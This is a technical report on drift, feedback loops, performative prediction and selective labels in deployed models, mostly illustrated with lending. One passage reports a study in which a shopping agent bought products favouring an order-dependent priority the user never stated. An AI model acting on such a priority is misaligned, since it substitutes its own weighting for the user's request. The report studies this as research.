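# Drift and feedback in deployed learning systems: how stale, incomplete or skewed data keeps a model at a poor solution

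## What drift and feedback mean in a deployed model

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer sets by fitting the formula to past examples. After an organisation deploys the model to make real decisions, the world keeps changing but the parameters don't. Engineers call the resulting mismatch drift, and they usually respond by retraining the model, which means fitting it again to newer examples. This works well if the new examples are independent of the model, but often they aren't. A lender's newest records cover the loans its current model approved, and a video site's newest clicks fall on the videos its current model put at the top of the page. A feedback loop is this cycle, in which a model's outputs affect the data later used to train or evaluate it.

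### One lender's model, step by step

Consumer credit is a convenient example because researchers on feedback often study it and some lenders' files are available for research. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay.

1. People apply. For each of them the lender records features x, such as income, existing debt and a credit score.
2. The model turns the features into a prediction ŷ = f(x), the estimated probability of default.
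3. The lender compares ŷ with a threshold τ and grants the loan if ŷ is below it.
4. Borrowers repay or default, and the lender records the outcome y, with y = 1 for a default.
5. Engineers add the new pairs (x, y) to the file, fit a new f and deploy it. The next applicants face the new model.

In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes most automated decisions, from job interviews to insurance, as following much the same pipeline, which means little of this is specific to banks.

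The data can go wrong at several points. Step 3 makes them incomplete, because an applicant without a loan can neither repay nor default. This problem is usually called selective labels. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyses records from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, of which 169 ended in default. The bank has no outcomes for the other 5,780, and these are not a random sample, because it rejected the people it judged most likely to default. The share of missing outcomes is larger at LendingClub, an American loan platform. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 53,367 loans the platform issued and 337,277 applications it rejected in 2012, so about 86% of the cases have no outcome.

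Step 4 makes the data stale. *Hidden Tails* keeps only loans that had ended in full repayment or default. That rule is sensible for an analyst, but a lender who uses it to train a model has to wait for loans to end. If a three-year loan runs to schedule, the lender can't record it as repaid until three years after the decision, and by then the applicants and the economy may have changed.

Data are skewed when some cases or values appear in the file out of proportion or in distorted form. Skew can enter at step 1, through who applies, and at step 5, through how the lender keeps its records. In the LendingClub files, the amount on an issued loan may have been reduced by the credit department, while the amount on a rejected application is the full request. The files also give an exact credit score for rejected applicants but the midpoint of a range for borrowers. A model that compares the two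 groups is therefore partly measuring differences in record-keeping. In the German files, a duration variable similarly had different categories for accepted and rejected applicants, although this did not change the conclusions.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use. To say which difference, it helps to split the joint distribution of features and outcomes into two factors:

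P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each kind of applicant is. P(y | x) is the chance that an applicant of that kind defaults, which the lender's model estimates. We can also split the same distribution as P(y) P(x | y), where P(y) is the overall frequency of default and P(x | y) describes what defaulters and repayers look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) uses the two splits to define three types of shift. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. In concept drift, P(y | x) changes and P(x) stays the same.

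The numbers here are invented to illustrate the difference. Suppose every applicant is either strong or weak, and the lender trained its model on the population in the top row.

| | Weak applicants | Default rate, strong | Default rate, weak | Default rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 25% | 2% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Label shift | 29% | 4% | 35% | 13% |
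| Concept drift | 25% | 2% | 30% | 9% |

Covariate shift occurs if the lender signs a deal with a discount retailer and twice as many weak applicants come in. Each is as risky as before, so the model's estimates remain correct and only the mix of applicants changes. Concept drift occurs if rents rise and leave weak applicants with less money for repayments. The same people apply, but a model that estimates their risk at 20% is now too low.

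In the label shift example, a downturn doubles the default rate from 6.5% to 13%, but the share of weak applicants stays at 77% among defaulters and 21% among repayers. Bayes' rule then gives the figures in the table. Both factors of the first split change, because there are somewhat more weak applicants and each kind of applicant is more likely to default. The same change in the world can therefore appear as one type of shift or as a mixture, depending on the split. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift subtle, which seems fair. The overall default rate rises in every row of the table, so a lender who watches only that number cannot tell which shift has occurred.

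The terms also vary between papers. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. It also reports the complaint that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common tasks, and studies a shift that combines them. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that "concept drift" can also refer loosely to any change over time in the process that generates the data. Here it means only a change in P(y | x).

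### Shift from outside and self-induced shift

These definitions don't specify a cause. A recession shifts the data regardless of what the lender's model does, and so does a change of equipment. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) gives the example of a model trained on one hospital's scans and deployed at another with different imaging devices. Economists and statisticians call this kind of shift exogenous.

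Self-induced shift comes from the deployed model. The standard example, with which Fybish and Susnjak open their review, is a bank whose model rates an applicant as a high risk. The bank responds with a higher interest rate, the payments become heavier, and the extra burden can cause the very default that the model predicted. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) expresses this kind of effect in one line:

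Y = g(X, Ŷ, ξ)

The outcome depends on the features, the prediction and noise ξ. Since Ŷ = f(X), a lender who replaces f also changes P(y | x), causing concept drift even though no applicant has changed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, think the lender could perhaps fix this by predicting default at a given interest rate. They consider another effect harder to fix. Customers learn what the model rewards and change their payment patterns to suit it, so the correlations in the historical data stop holding.

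Most of the literature calls self-induced shift "performative" shift, after the philosophers' term for an utterance, such as a promise, that does something instead of describing something. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives "model-induced" and "decision-dependent" as synonyms, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) contrasts "performative drift" with "intrinsic drift", which comes from other sources.

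Real systems mostly have both. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data at time t as a mixture:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

D(θ) is the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, P_t is a distribution that the model does not influence, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight on P_t. As α_t falls from 1 to 0, the data go from being unaffected by the lender's model to changing only in response to it. The formula is a simplification, but it shows why the two sources are hard to separate in practice. The lender's records contain only the mixture, so a rise in defaults among weak applicants could come from higher rents or from the interest rates that the lender began charging them last spring.

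### Where feedback enters the pipeline

The term "feedback loop" covers several mechanisms. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), Pagan, Baumann and colleagues sort them by the part of the pipeline that the decision affects. They borrow the distinction between open and closed loops from dynamical systems theory. Signals in an open loop run from applicant to decision and stop there, whereas a closed loop returns the decision as an input to an earlier stage. Pagan and colleagues checked their scheme against 24 papers and found five kinds of loop, all of which can occur in lending, even at the same time.

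| Loop | What the decision changes | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the pipeline | People from a group with many rejections stop applying |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A loan improves or damages someone's actual ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | The credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |
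| ML model | Which cases reach the training file | Only approved applicants yield a repayment record |

Unlike the other loops, the ML model loop can operate while the population stays the same. Even if the applicants, their scores and their chances of repaying don't change, the lender's file will be skewed, because the lending decision determines which part of the population enters it. Under Pagan and colleagues' definition, retraining on cases that the lender adds regardless of its decisions doesn't create this loop. Likewise, a decision's effect on outcomes creates a loop only if someone reuses those outcomes, for instance to retrain the model.

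Some loops have an adversarial form, in which people respond strategically. In an adversarial feature loop, for example, an applicant may open several credit lines to improve a score without becoming any better at repaying. If applicants instead improve their finances to meet the lender's rule, that is the individual loop, and it should benefit the lender. Data on scores alone may not be enough to distinguish the two.

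The strength of a feedback loop depends on details that modellers often have to assume. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) adds points to a borrower's score after repayment, subtracts points after default, and leaves the score unchanged after a rejection. If repayment adds 50 points and default removes 150, granting a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below 75%. *FairSense* (2025) instead assumes that rejected applicants try other lenders and that each application triggers a credit check, which lowers their score, so even a rejection feeds back into the features.

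A feedback loop can settle at a lopsided state or an accurate one, depending on how it is set up, as two simulations by Pagan and colleagues show. In the first, a recommender system served 1,000 users in two groups, one of them less interested on average in the item on offer. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 users to 89, and it stayed there. In the second, the system initially recorded one group's interest as lower than it was. Each recommendation gave the system new evidence about the user, and this feature loop removed the error. Both are toy models, and the first result depends heavily on the rule that users without a recommendation leave.

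An earlier, rougher classification appears in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), in which Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google applied the concept of technical debt, the later work created by building software quickly, to machine learning. They count feedback as a source of "analysis debt" because it makes a model's behaviour hard to predict before release. They define a direct feedback loop as one in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, which is close to the ML model loop in the table. They regard bandit algorithms, which deliberately try uncertain options to learn about them, as the theoretically correct remedy, but warn that these may not scale to the number of possible actions in real products. Some randomisation, or keeping part of the data out of the model's influence, can reduce the problem.

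In a hidden feedback loop, two systems affect each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system might pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews beside them, and improving either changes what users click on in both. The systems can belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues mention two investment firms whose trading models react to each other's bids. The credit checks in *FairSense* suggest a similar loop in lending, in which one bank's rejections lower the scores that another bank's model takes as input. Neither bank would find the loop by inspecting its own code. Loops are harder to detect when they act gradually, as they may when engineers update their models infrequently.

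### Two senses of persistent local optimum

A persistent local optimum is a solution that ordinary retraining keeps returning to, even though a better one exists. The phrase has two senses, and the remedy is different for each.

In the optimiser's sense, the data are fixed and the problem is in the search. Training usually adjusts the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model fits its examples. The loss can be pictured as a landscape over all possible weights. If the landscape has several valleys, the search may stop in a shallow one, where every small step leads uphill, even though there is a deeper valley elsewhere. A different starting point or a better search method may find the deeper valley.

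Training may work flawlessly by the system's own measure and still produce a poor model. Suppose a lender's first model wrongly rates self-employed applicants as bad risks and the lender refuses all of them. Its records then contain no self-employed borrowers who repaid. The next model fits those records as well as any model could, but the records may give no basis for rating self-employed applicants differently. The system has reached a stable point, where retraining returns the same model because that model best fits the data its own deployment produces. Calling this model an "optimum" is slightly generous, because it is the best only for a particular dataset. As Kehrenberg and colleagues stress, that neither implies nor follows from being the best model to deploy. More computing power or a better optimiser won't help, because the records lack the evidence needed to correct the error.

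The two senses are connected. Performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces, so the parameters affect it through both the predictions and the data. Lee and Zrnic note that feedback can therefore make this risk non-convex, possibly with several local minima, even where the loss on any fixed dataset is convex and has only one. A lender with a simple model that is easy to train on any given dataset can still face this problem once the model's influence on the data is included. The rest of this report is mainly about the system's sense.

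### Objective drift

Besides changes in the data, a deployed model can undergo objective drift, used here to mean a change in what the training signal rewards in practice, relative to the intended goal, while the loss formula stays the same. Suppose the lender trains its model to predict recorded defaults, and its collections department starts moving struggling borrowers into new loans before they miss enough payments to count as defaults. The loss formula and the name of the "default" column haven't changed, but a low value in that column no longer means that borrowers are paying the money back.

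The term "objective drift" has no settled meaning in the literature. *PRAXIS* (2026), which studies models that improve themselves, defines it as the largest change in the training objective from one step to the next. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) use it for the adoption of a priority the user never stated by a shopping agent, a program that buys things on a user's behalf. They asked an agent for a laptop that was both light and long-lasting and varied only the order of the two wishes. Among the products it had inspected, the agent bought the best one on the first-named wish in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. The experiment involved no retraining. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) discuss a related worry about agents under the headings of objective stability and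 goal drift. Even "drift" rarely has a precise or unified meaning across fields, as *Enactive Drift Regulation and the Emergence Machine* (2026) observes.

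## How repeated retraining settles at a fixed point, and why it can be a bad one

The lender that turned away every self-employed applicant got the same model back at each refit, because its records held no evidence against it. Most organisations that retrain hope instead that a few rounds on fresh data will make the model match the world. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this happens in a 2020 paper, *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the later survey. Most later work on the subject uses their definitions.

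### A distribution for every model

As in Lee and Zrnic's mixture formula, D(θ) is the data distribution that a model with parameters θ produces. Perdomo and his co-authors call D the distribution map. The lender doesn't know this map. When it deploys a model with parameters θ, it gets a sample from D(θ) but no direct information about the distribution any other model would produce. The framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution, so it leaves out recessions and other changes that the model doesn't cause.

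If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z = (x, y), its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ)

The performative optimum θ_PO is the model with the lowest performative risk. Repeated retraining solves a different problem, because it takes the data of the last model θ_t as given and minimises only over the predictions:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z from D(θ_t)

A stable point θ_PS is a model for which this step returns θ_PS again.

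An example from the paper shows how the stable point and the optimum can differ. In a lending version of it, applicants are either risky (x = 1) or safe (x = −1). The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where ε is the strength of the feedback, which again acts through the interest rate. Under squared loss, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the stable model predicts that 75% of risky applicants will default, and exactly 75% do. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% default. Its predictions are further from the true rates, yet its loss is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme predictions push the default rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

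### When retraining converges

The convergence theorem in *Performative Prediction* has three assumptions, each with its own constant.

- **Sensitivity, ε.** If two models are a distance d apart in their parameters, their data distributions are at most εd apart. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other.
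- **Strong convexity, γ.** As a function of θ, the loss curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a bowl of curvature γ. Each dataset therefore has a single best model.
- **Smoothness, β.** If a data point moves by a distance d, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most βd. The same limit applies when θ moves.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges from any starting model to a unique stable point. Suppose two otherwise identical lenders start with models a distance d apart. Their data are then at most εd apart, so the slopes of their expected losses differ by at most βεd. When the loss has curvature γ, that difference can move its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance between the lenders' models by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If this ratio is 0.75, ten rounds close at least 94% of the gap.

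Without these assumptions, retraining may never settle. If the loss is linear in θ, for example, the refit can alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. But the condition is a worst-case guarantee, and particular systems can converge without meeting it. The researchers simulated a lender with the records of 18,357 borrowers from a public Kaggle dataset and let applicants adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining settled within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. A variant that needs less computation, because it takes a single gradient step per round, also converged for small ε, although none of the values they tried met the paper's condition for it. The simulated applicants followed a formula, so the simulation tests the mathematics but is weak evidence of how strongly real borrowers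 respond.

The paper also shows that every stable point lies within 2L_zε/γ of every performative optimum, where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss changes as a data point moves. This suggests that when feedback is weak and the loss is strongly curved, a lender whose retraining has converged has a model close to the best one it could deploy.

### A stable point that is the worst point

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that L_z is often so large that the bound is useless. In their example the model is a single number θ, and deploying it makes every data point equal to εθ. The loss is

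ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + γθ²/2

When β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ ranges from −1 to 1, the convergence condition holds because 0.75 is less than 1. The best model for data at z is θ = z, so retraining maps θ to 0.75θ and converges to 0, the only stable point. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model in the range, while the best ones are at the two ends.

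| Round | Deployed θ | Its loss on its own data | Loss of the refit on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | −0.250 | −0.281 |
| 1 | 0.750 | −0.141 | −0.158 |
| 2 | 0.563 | −0.079 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.422 | −0.044 | −0.050 |

A lender who starts at θ = 1 already has an optimal model, but retraining moves away from it, and no single refit looks wrong. On the current data, the refit θ = 0.75 has a loss of −0.281, against −0.250 for the old model, so it would look better in any offline comparison, even on fresh records from the same period. Once the lender deploys it, the data move from 0.75 to 0.5625 and its loss rises to −0.141. The next refit again looks better than the model it replaces and again does worse in use. The distance bound holds here but is uninformative, because it only places the stable point within 1.5 of an optimum, and every model in the range is within 1 of the stable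 point.

With β = γ = 1, the loss function equals ½(z − θ)² − ½z², which is squared error plus a reward for outcomes far from zero. The reward doesn't contain θ, so it has no effect on any refit. An organisation that used plain squared error would go through the same models (1, 0.75, 0.5625 and so on), but its best point would be 0. So no one can tell from the sequence of refits whether retraining is approaching the best model or the worst. That depends on whether the organisation also cares about outcomes, as a lender does when it wants repaid loans as well as accurate forecasts.

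Retraining can also settle at a poor model when the loss is plain squared error. In another example from Miller and colleagues, outcomes have the same mean μ under every model, but their standard deviation is εθ, so a larger θ makes them noisier. Retraining moves to θ = μ in one step and stays there. With μ = 1 and ε = 1, the expected value of ½(z − θ)² is 0.5 at this stable point and 0.25 at θ = 0.5. Retraining misses the better model because each round fits θ as if the noise were fixed, when it actually depends on θ.

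Miller and colleagues found another important threshold at γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. In the example in the table, the performative risk is a bowl with its lowest point at 0 when ε is below this value, and the bowl turns upside down when ε is above it. So for any ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges to the worst model. More generally, the performative risk is convex for ε up to γ/(2β) if the problem also satisfies mixture dominance. This condition requires that, for any fixed model, the data from an average of two deployed models cause no more loss than a mixture of the data from each. Convexity helps when minimizing the performative risk directly, because it rules out separate local minima. It doesn't fix retraining, which doesn't minimize the performative risk. In the example with noisy outcomes, the performative risk is convex for every ε, and retraining still converges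 to a point away from the minimum.

### When outcomes contain a signal of their own

In the example that ends at the worst point, the data contain nothing except the model's influence: deploy θ = 0 and every outcome is 0. Real outcomes usually depend on something else as well. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, builds a much more optimistic theory on this observation. Suppose a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions a more prominent place. If the site deploys a predictor h, the average watch time of video x is

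E[Y | x] = α f*(x) + β h(x)

The function f* could be the quality of the video. It doesn't depend on the model, and Hardt calls it the stable signal. The weight β is now the strength of the feedback and has nothing to do with the smoothness constant above. The site fits each new predictor by squared error, with an optional penalty δ on large predictions, which is a form of regularisation. At every x the best fit is then

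f_{t+1} = (α f* + β f_t) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point of this rule is α f*/(1 + δ − β), and each refit multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ).

If α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and the penalty is zero, 90% of the weight is on the site's own prediction and the fixed point is f*. The error shrinks by a tenth each round, so it halves about every 6.6 rounds. Suppose a good video deserves 10 minutes and a weak one 4, but the first model swaps these two values.

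| Refits | Prediction, good video | Prediction, weak video |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 4.1 |

The order is right from the seventh refit on, so a site that retrains weekly would undo a completely wrong ranking in less than two months. The ranking recovers even though the model's own influence has nine times the weight of quality, because each refit carries over only 90% of the model's previous influence but adds the full contribution of f* again.

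The predictions reach the right level here only because α and β add up to 1. With β = 0.8 they would settle at half of f*, and with β = 0.95 at twice f*. In general, retraining recovers the ranking of the videos but not how good they are. The ranking may be enough for a list of recommendations, but a lender who sets an interest rate from a predicted probability of default also needs the level.

Without a penalty, feedback with β above 1 makes the predictions diverge. With α = 0.1 and β = 3, each refit triples the error. A penalty of δ = 6 lowers that factor to 3/7, and the predictions settle at f*/40. Actual watch times are then seven times as long as predicted, but the predictions rank the videos correctly. In this model, the site can estimate β from successive refits and use it to correct the level. The unpenalised problem also has a stable point, at −f*/20, but it is far worse because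 it ranks the videos in exactly the reverse order.

If only the ranking matters, the site can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after every refit. Hardt proves that this recovers the direction of f* under any positive feedback, unless the first model is the exact reverse of f*. Convergence slows as the feedback gets stronger. Each round multiplies the error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictor and f*, by at most β/(α + β). With α = 0.1 and β = 3, this factor is about 0.97, so halving the error can take 21 rounds.

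The most important of several assumptions behind these results is that every case keeps appearing in the data. Deployment can make a video a thousand times rarer without changing the fixed point, because the best prediction for that video depends only on its own average outcome. The assumption fails if a site stops showing some videos or a lender stops lending to some applicants, and then the records hold no signal to recover (the next section covers this loss of support). The theory also assumes exact averages, but a very rare video has a noisy average in any real log. For training on one sample at a time, Hardt must also assume that the features keep a minimum amount of variation in every direction under every deployed model.

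The ranking is also reliable only if feedback is about equally strong for all cases. Hardt allows β to differ between cases, and the fixed point is then α f*(x)/(1 + δ − β(x)). Suppose a video of quality 10 has a feedback weight of 0.5 and one of quality 6 has a weight of 0.9, perhaps because the site plays it automatically after other videos. With α = 0.1 and no penalty, the predictions settle at 2 and 6, so the weaker video ranks first. A penalty of δ = 9 gives 0.105 and 0.066, which restores the right order because the difference in feedback is small relative to the penalty, but these predictions are only about a hundredth of the true qualities.

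Hardt's optimism and the worst-case example are compatible, because recovering a signal's direction and minimizing performative risk are different goals. If we add a constant signal of 0.1 to the data in that example, so that z = 0.1 + 0.75θ, retraining converges to θ = 0.4. This has the same sign as the signal, as the theory predicts, but the loss there is −0.08, compared with −0.35 at θ = 1. So retraining can recover the direction of a signal and still end up far from the lowest performative risk. Hardt makes a similar argument about language models that train partly on their own output.

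### Strong feedback in general

Hardt's fixed points are easy to compute because he gives the model's influence a simple form. When feedback is strong and takes a more general form, a stable point can be hard even to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) study the ratio ρ = εβ/γ from the convergence theorem, where β is again the smoothness constant. They prove that computing an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard once ρ is even slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for its hardest problems.

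The hardness result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the parameters, provided the parameters must stay within fixed limits. (Without limits, a known linear response reduces the task to solving a system of linear equations.) Anagnostides and colleagues also show that any procedure that learns about the data only by deploying models and observing the refits may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so a better retraining schedule can't solve the problem in general. These are worst-case results, and in low dimensions the hardness proof requires extreme precision, so a particular lender's problem may be much easier.

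Adding a penalty raises γ and so pushes ρ below 1, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the video example, the penalty replaced a bad fixed point with a good one, but we could tell which was which only because we knew f* and wanted the ranking to follow it.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the difficulty by accepting a random mixture of models as a solution. Their result concerns online learning algorithms, which repeatedly choose a model, receive data and update the model. The regret of such an algorithm is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round falls towards zero whatever data it receives.

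The procedure runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models, and draws one at random for each new case. Farina and Perdomo prove that this mixture is stable up to an error of Regret/T, meaning that no single model would lower the expected loss by more than that on the data the mixture produces. They assume nothing about how the data respond to the models, so the response can be strong or change in sudden jumps. The no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who picks the data after seeing the model, so it also covers any population that responds to predictions.

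Sudden jumps are common in practice because organisations often act on a cut-off. Suppose a school gives extra help whenever the predicted chance of graduating is ½ or less, and that every student who gets help graduates and no one else does. If the model predicts 0, everyone gets help and graduates, so the refit predicts 1. Then nobody gets help and nobody graduates, so the next refit predicts 0 again. No stable model exists, and the squared loss is 1 in every round. If the school instead retrains on all its past records, its predictions run 0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and approach ½, where the loss is ¼, the lowest possible. The numbers are exaggerated, but Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools that the likelihood of graduating does jump at such a cut-off.

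Retraining on the full history is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex, and the error then shrinks roughly as log(T)/T over T rounds of retraining. Farina and Perdomo take this as an explanation of why ordinary practice doesn't usually produce runaway loops. That seems plausible, but the guarantee covers the mixture of all past models, whereas most organisations deploy only the latest one, often fitted to a recent window of data. A bank that used the mixture would also have to pick a model at random for each applicant, so two identical applicants could get different answers.

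Retraining on the full history can still lead to a stable but bad solution. In the example that ends at the worst point, it also approaches θ = 0, but much more slowly. A lender who starts at θ = 1 is still at about 0.26 after 100 rounds, whereas retraining on the latest data alone would have brought θ almost to 0 by then. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximise the performative risk, and they leave open which conditions on the data would rule this out.

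Several organisations can also make each other's retraining unstable. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) represents their influences as a matrix whose entry in row i and column j limits how far a change in organisation j's model can move organisation i's next refit. If the spectral radius of the matrix, its largest long-run growth factor, is below 1, everyone's retraining converges. Suppose two lenders each have a limit of 0.5 on their effect on their own refits and 0.6 on their effect on the other's. Each would converge alone, but the spectral radius is 1.1, so if the responses are as strong as the limits allow, their models move away from any equilibrium. Neither lender could detect this from its own feedback strength. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret result also holds here, whatever the spectral radius, but again only for a mixture over the lenders' joint history.

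### Modelling how the data respond

To reach a performative optimum, a lender has to account for how its model changes the data, which retraining ignores. In the example with data at 0.75θ, a small change in θ affects the loss both directly and by moving the data. At θ = 1, the slope of the loss with the data held fixed is +0.25, so a smaller θ looks better. Retraining uses only this slope. The movement of the data contributes a slope of −0.75, which brings the total to −0.5, so a smaller θ is in fact worse.

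One way to estimate the full slope is to deploy slightly different models and compare the losses that result. Such derivative-free methods need no theory of how people respond, but they are slow. To get within Δ of the lowest performative risk with d parameters, they need on the order of d²/Δ² samples. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs only about d/Δ if the response is linear:

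1. Deploy many models with random parameters θ and record the data that each one produces.
2. Regress the data on the parameters, which gives an estimate μ̂ of how far the data move per unit of θ.
3. Deploy the model θ = 0 repeatedly to collect baseline data z₀ that are free of the model's influence.
4. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated data z₀ + μ̂θ.

In the one-number example, the baseline is 0 and the regression gives 0.75. The last step then minimises −0.25θ², and the lender ends up at θ = 1 or θ = −1. The lender uses the same kind of data as retraining does, but can see the response because the data comes from several models at once.

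Miller and colleagues used the credit simulator from 2020 to compare two methods that target performative risk, one two-stage and one derivative-free, with two gradient-based forms of retraining. With very weak feedback (ε = 0.0001), both methods reached clearly higher accuracy than retraining. The two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the derivative-free one had not fully converged after a million. With very strong feedback (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stopped improving early, and the derivative-free method never reached a useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. These results favour the two-stage method, but the simulator suits it unusually well because its applicants shift their features by a fixed multiple of θ, exactly as the method assumes. If real applicants responded differently, the regression would be wrong and the lender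 would optimise its model for a population that doesn't exist.

Even if a lender correctly models how applicants respond to its classifier, a good classifier may still be hard to find. Earlier work showed that finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard when applicants adjust their features strategically. Anagnostides and colleagues add that there is probably no efficient way to find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that the lender can't improve by changing its decision on any one type of applicant.

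The first stage also experiments on real people, since a lender who deploys random models will refuse some good applicants and lend to some who can't repay. A method that accounts for its influence on people can also exploit it. In the two-group lending example, the performative optimum had the lower loss because it pushed more risky applicants into default, which made them easier to predict. Retraining wouldn't find that solution because it ignores its effect on people. Miller and colleagues therefore advise that in settings such as credit scoring, the loss function should weigh predictive accuracy against the harm the model's influence can do.

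## Incomplete data: decisions that hide the outcomes of their alternatives

The convergence results in the last section, including Hardt's, assume that the lender sees outcomes for every kind of applicant, but real lenders see repayments only from the people they approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term for this problem, "selective labels", to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example is bail. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, which is what a risk model for judges is supposed to predict. Researchers have also found that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

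### A segment that closes after ten loans

Suppose a lender divides applicants into segments. It estimates each segment's repayment rate as the share of past loans that borrowers repaid, and it stops lending to a segment when the estimate falls below 0.6. A new segment has a true rate of 0.7, so it is worth serving. The lender makes ten loans there and then checks the estimate. The number of repayments K follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or fewer is

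P(K ≤ 5) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(10−k), for k from 0 to 5, which is about 0.15

In about 15% of cases, the lender closes a good segment. After that it makes no more loans there, so every later refit uses the same ten records and returns the same estimate. If the lender checks again after 20 loans, the chance that it has closed the segment rises to about 20%.

Overestimates don't last, because the lender keeps lending and later defaults bring the estimate down. For example, a segment with a true repayment rate of 0.5 has a 38% chance of six or more repayments from its first ten loans, but further lending will correct the estimate. Over time, most of the large errors that remain are underestimates in closed segments. If half of all new segments have a true rate of 0.7 and half have 0.5, about 19% of those that close at the first check have the higher rate. The lender can't see this in its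 loan performance because it no longer lends in those segments.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining on accepted cases alone can go as wrong as the available models allow, even when nobody reacts to the model. In the proof, all of a lender's applicants would repay. Ninety per cent are of a common type (x = −1) and 10% are of a rare type (x = 1). The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and some limit B, and the lender accepts anyone whose score θx is at least 0. The best fit to everyone's outcomes is θ = 0, which gives both types a score of 0, so the lender accepts everyone. But if θ is even slightly positive, the lender rejects the common type. Its records then contain only borrowers of the rare type, all of whom repaid, and refitting the model to those records raises θ to B. The lender continues to refuse 90% of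 its applicants, although all of them would have repaid.

The example is artificial because the model can't represent that both types repay, but it shows how much the starting point matters. A lender that starts at exactly θ = 0 accepts everyone, sees every outcome and stays there, so both ends of the range are stable points.

### Incomplete learning in pricing

Economists have studied a similar problem in pricing since the 1970s. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared a seller who doesn't know the demand for a product to a gambler choosing between two slot machines with unknown odds. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises his result: even a seller who follows the optimal policy isn't certain to learn the true demand. Experiments cost money now and their benefits come later, so a seller who discounts future profits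 may reasonably stop experimenting while still holding a wrong belief, an outcome economists call incomplete learning.

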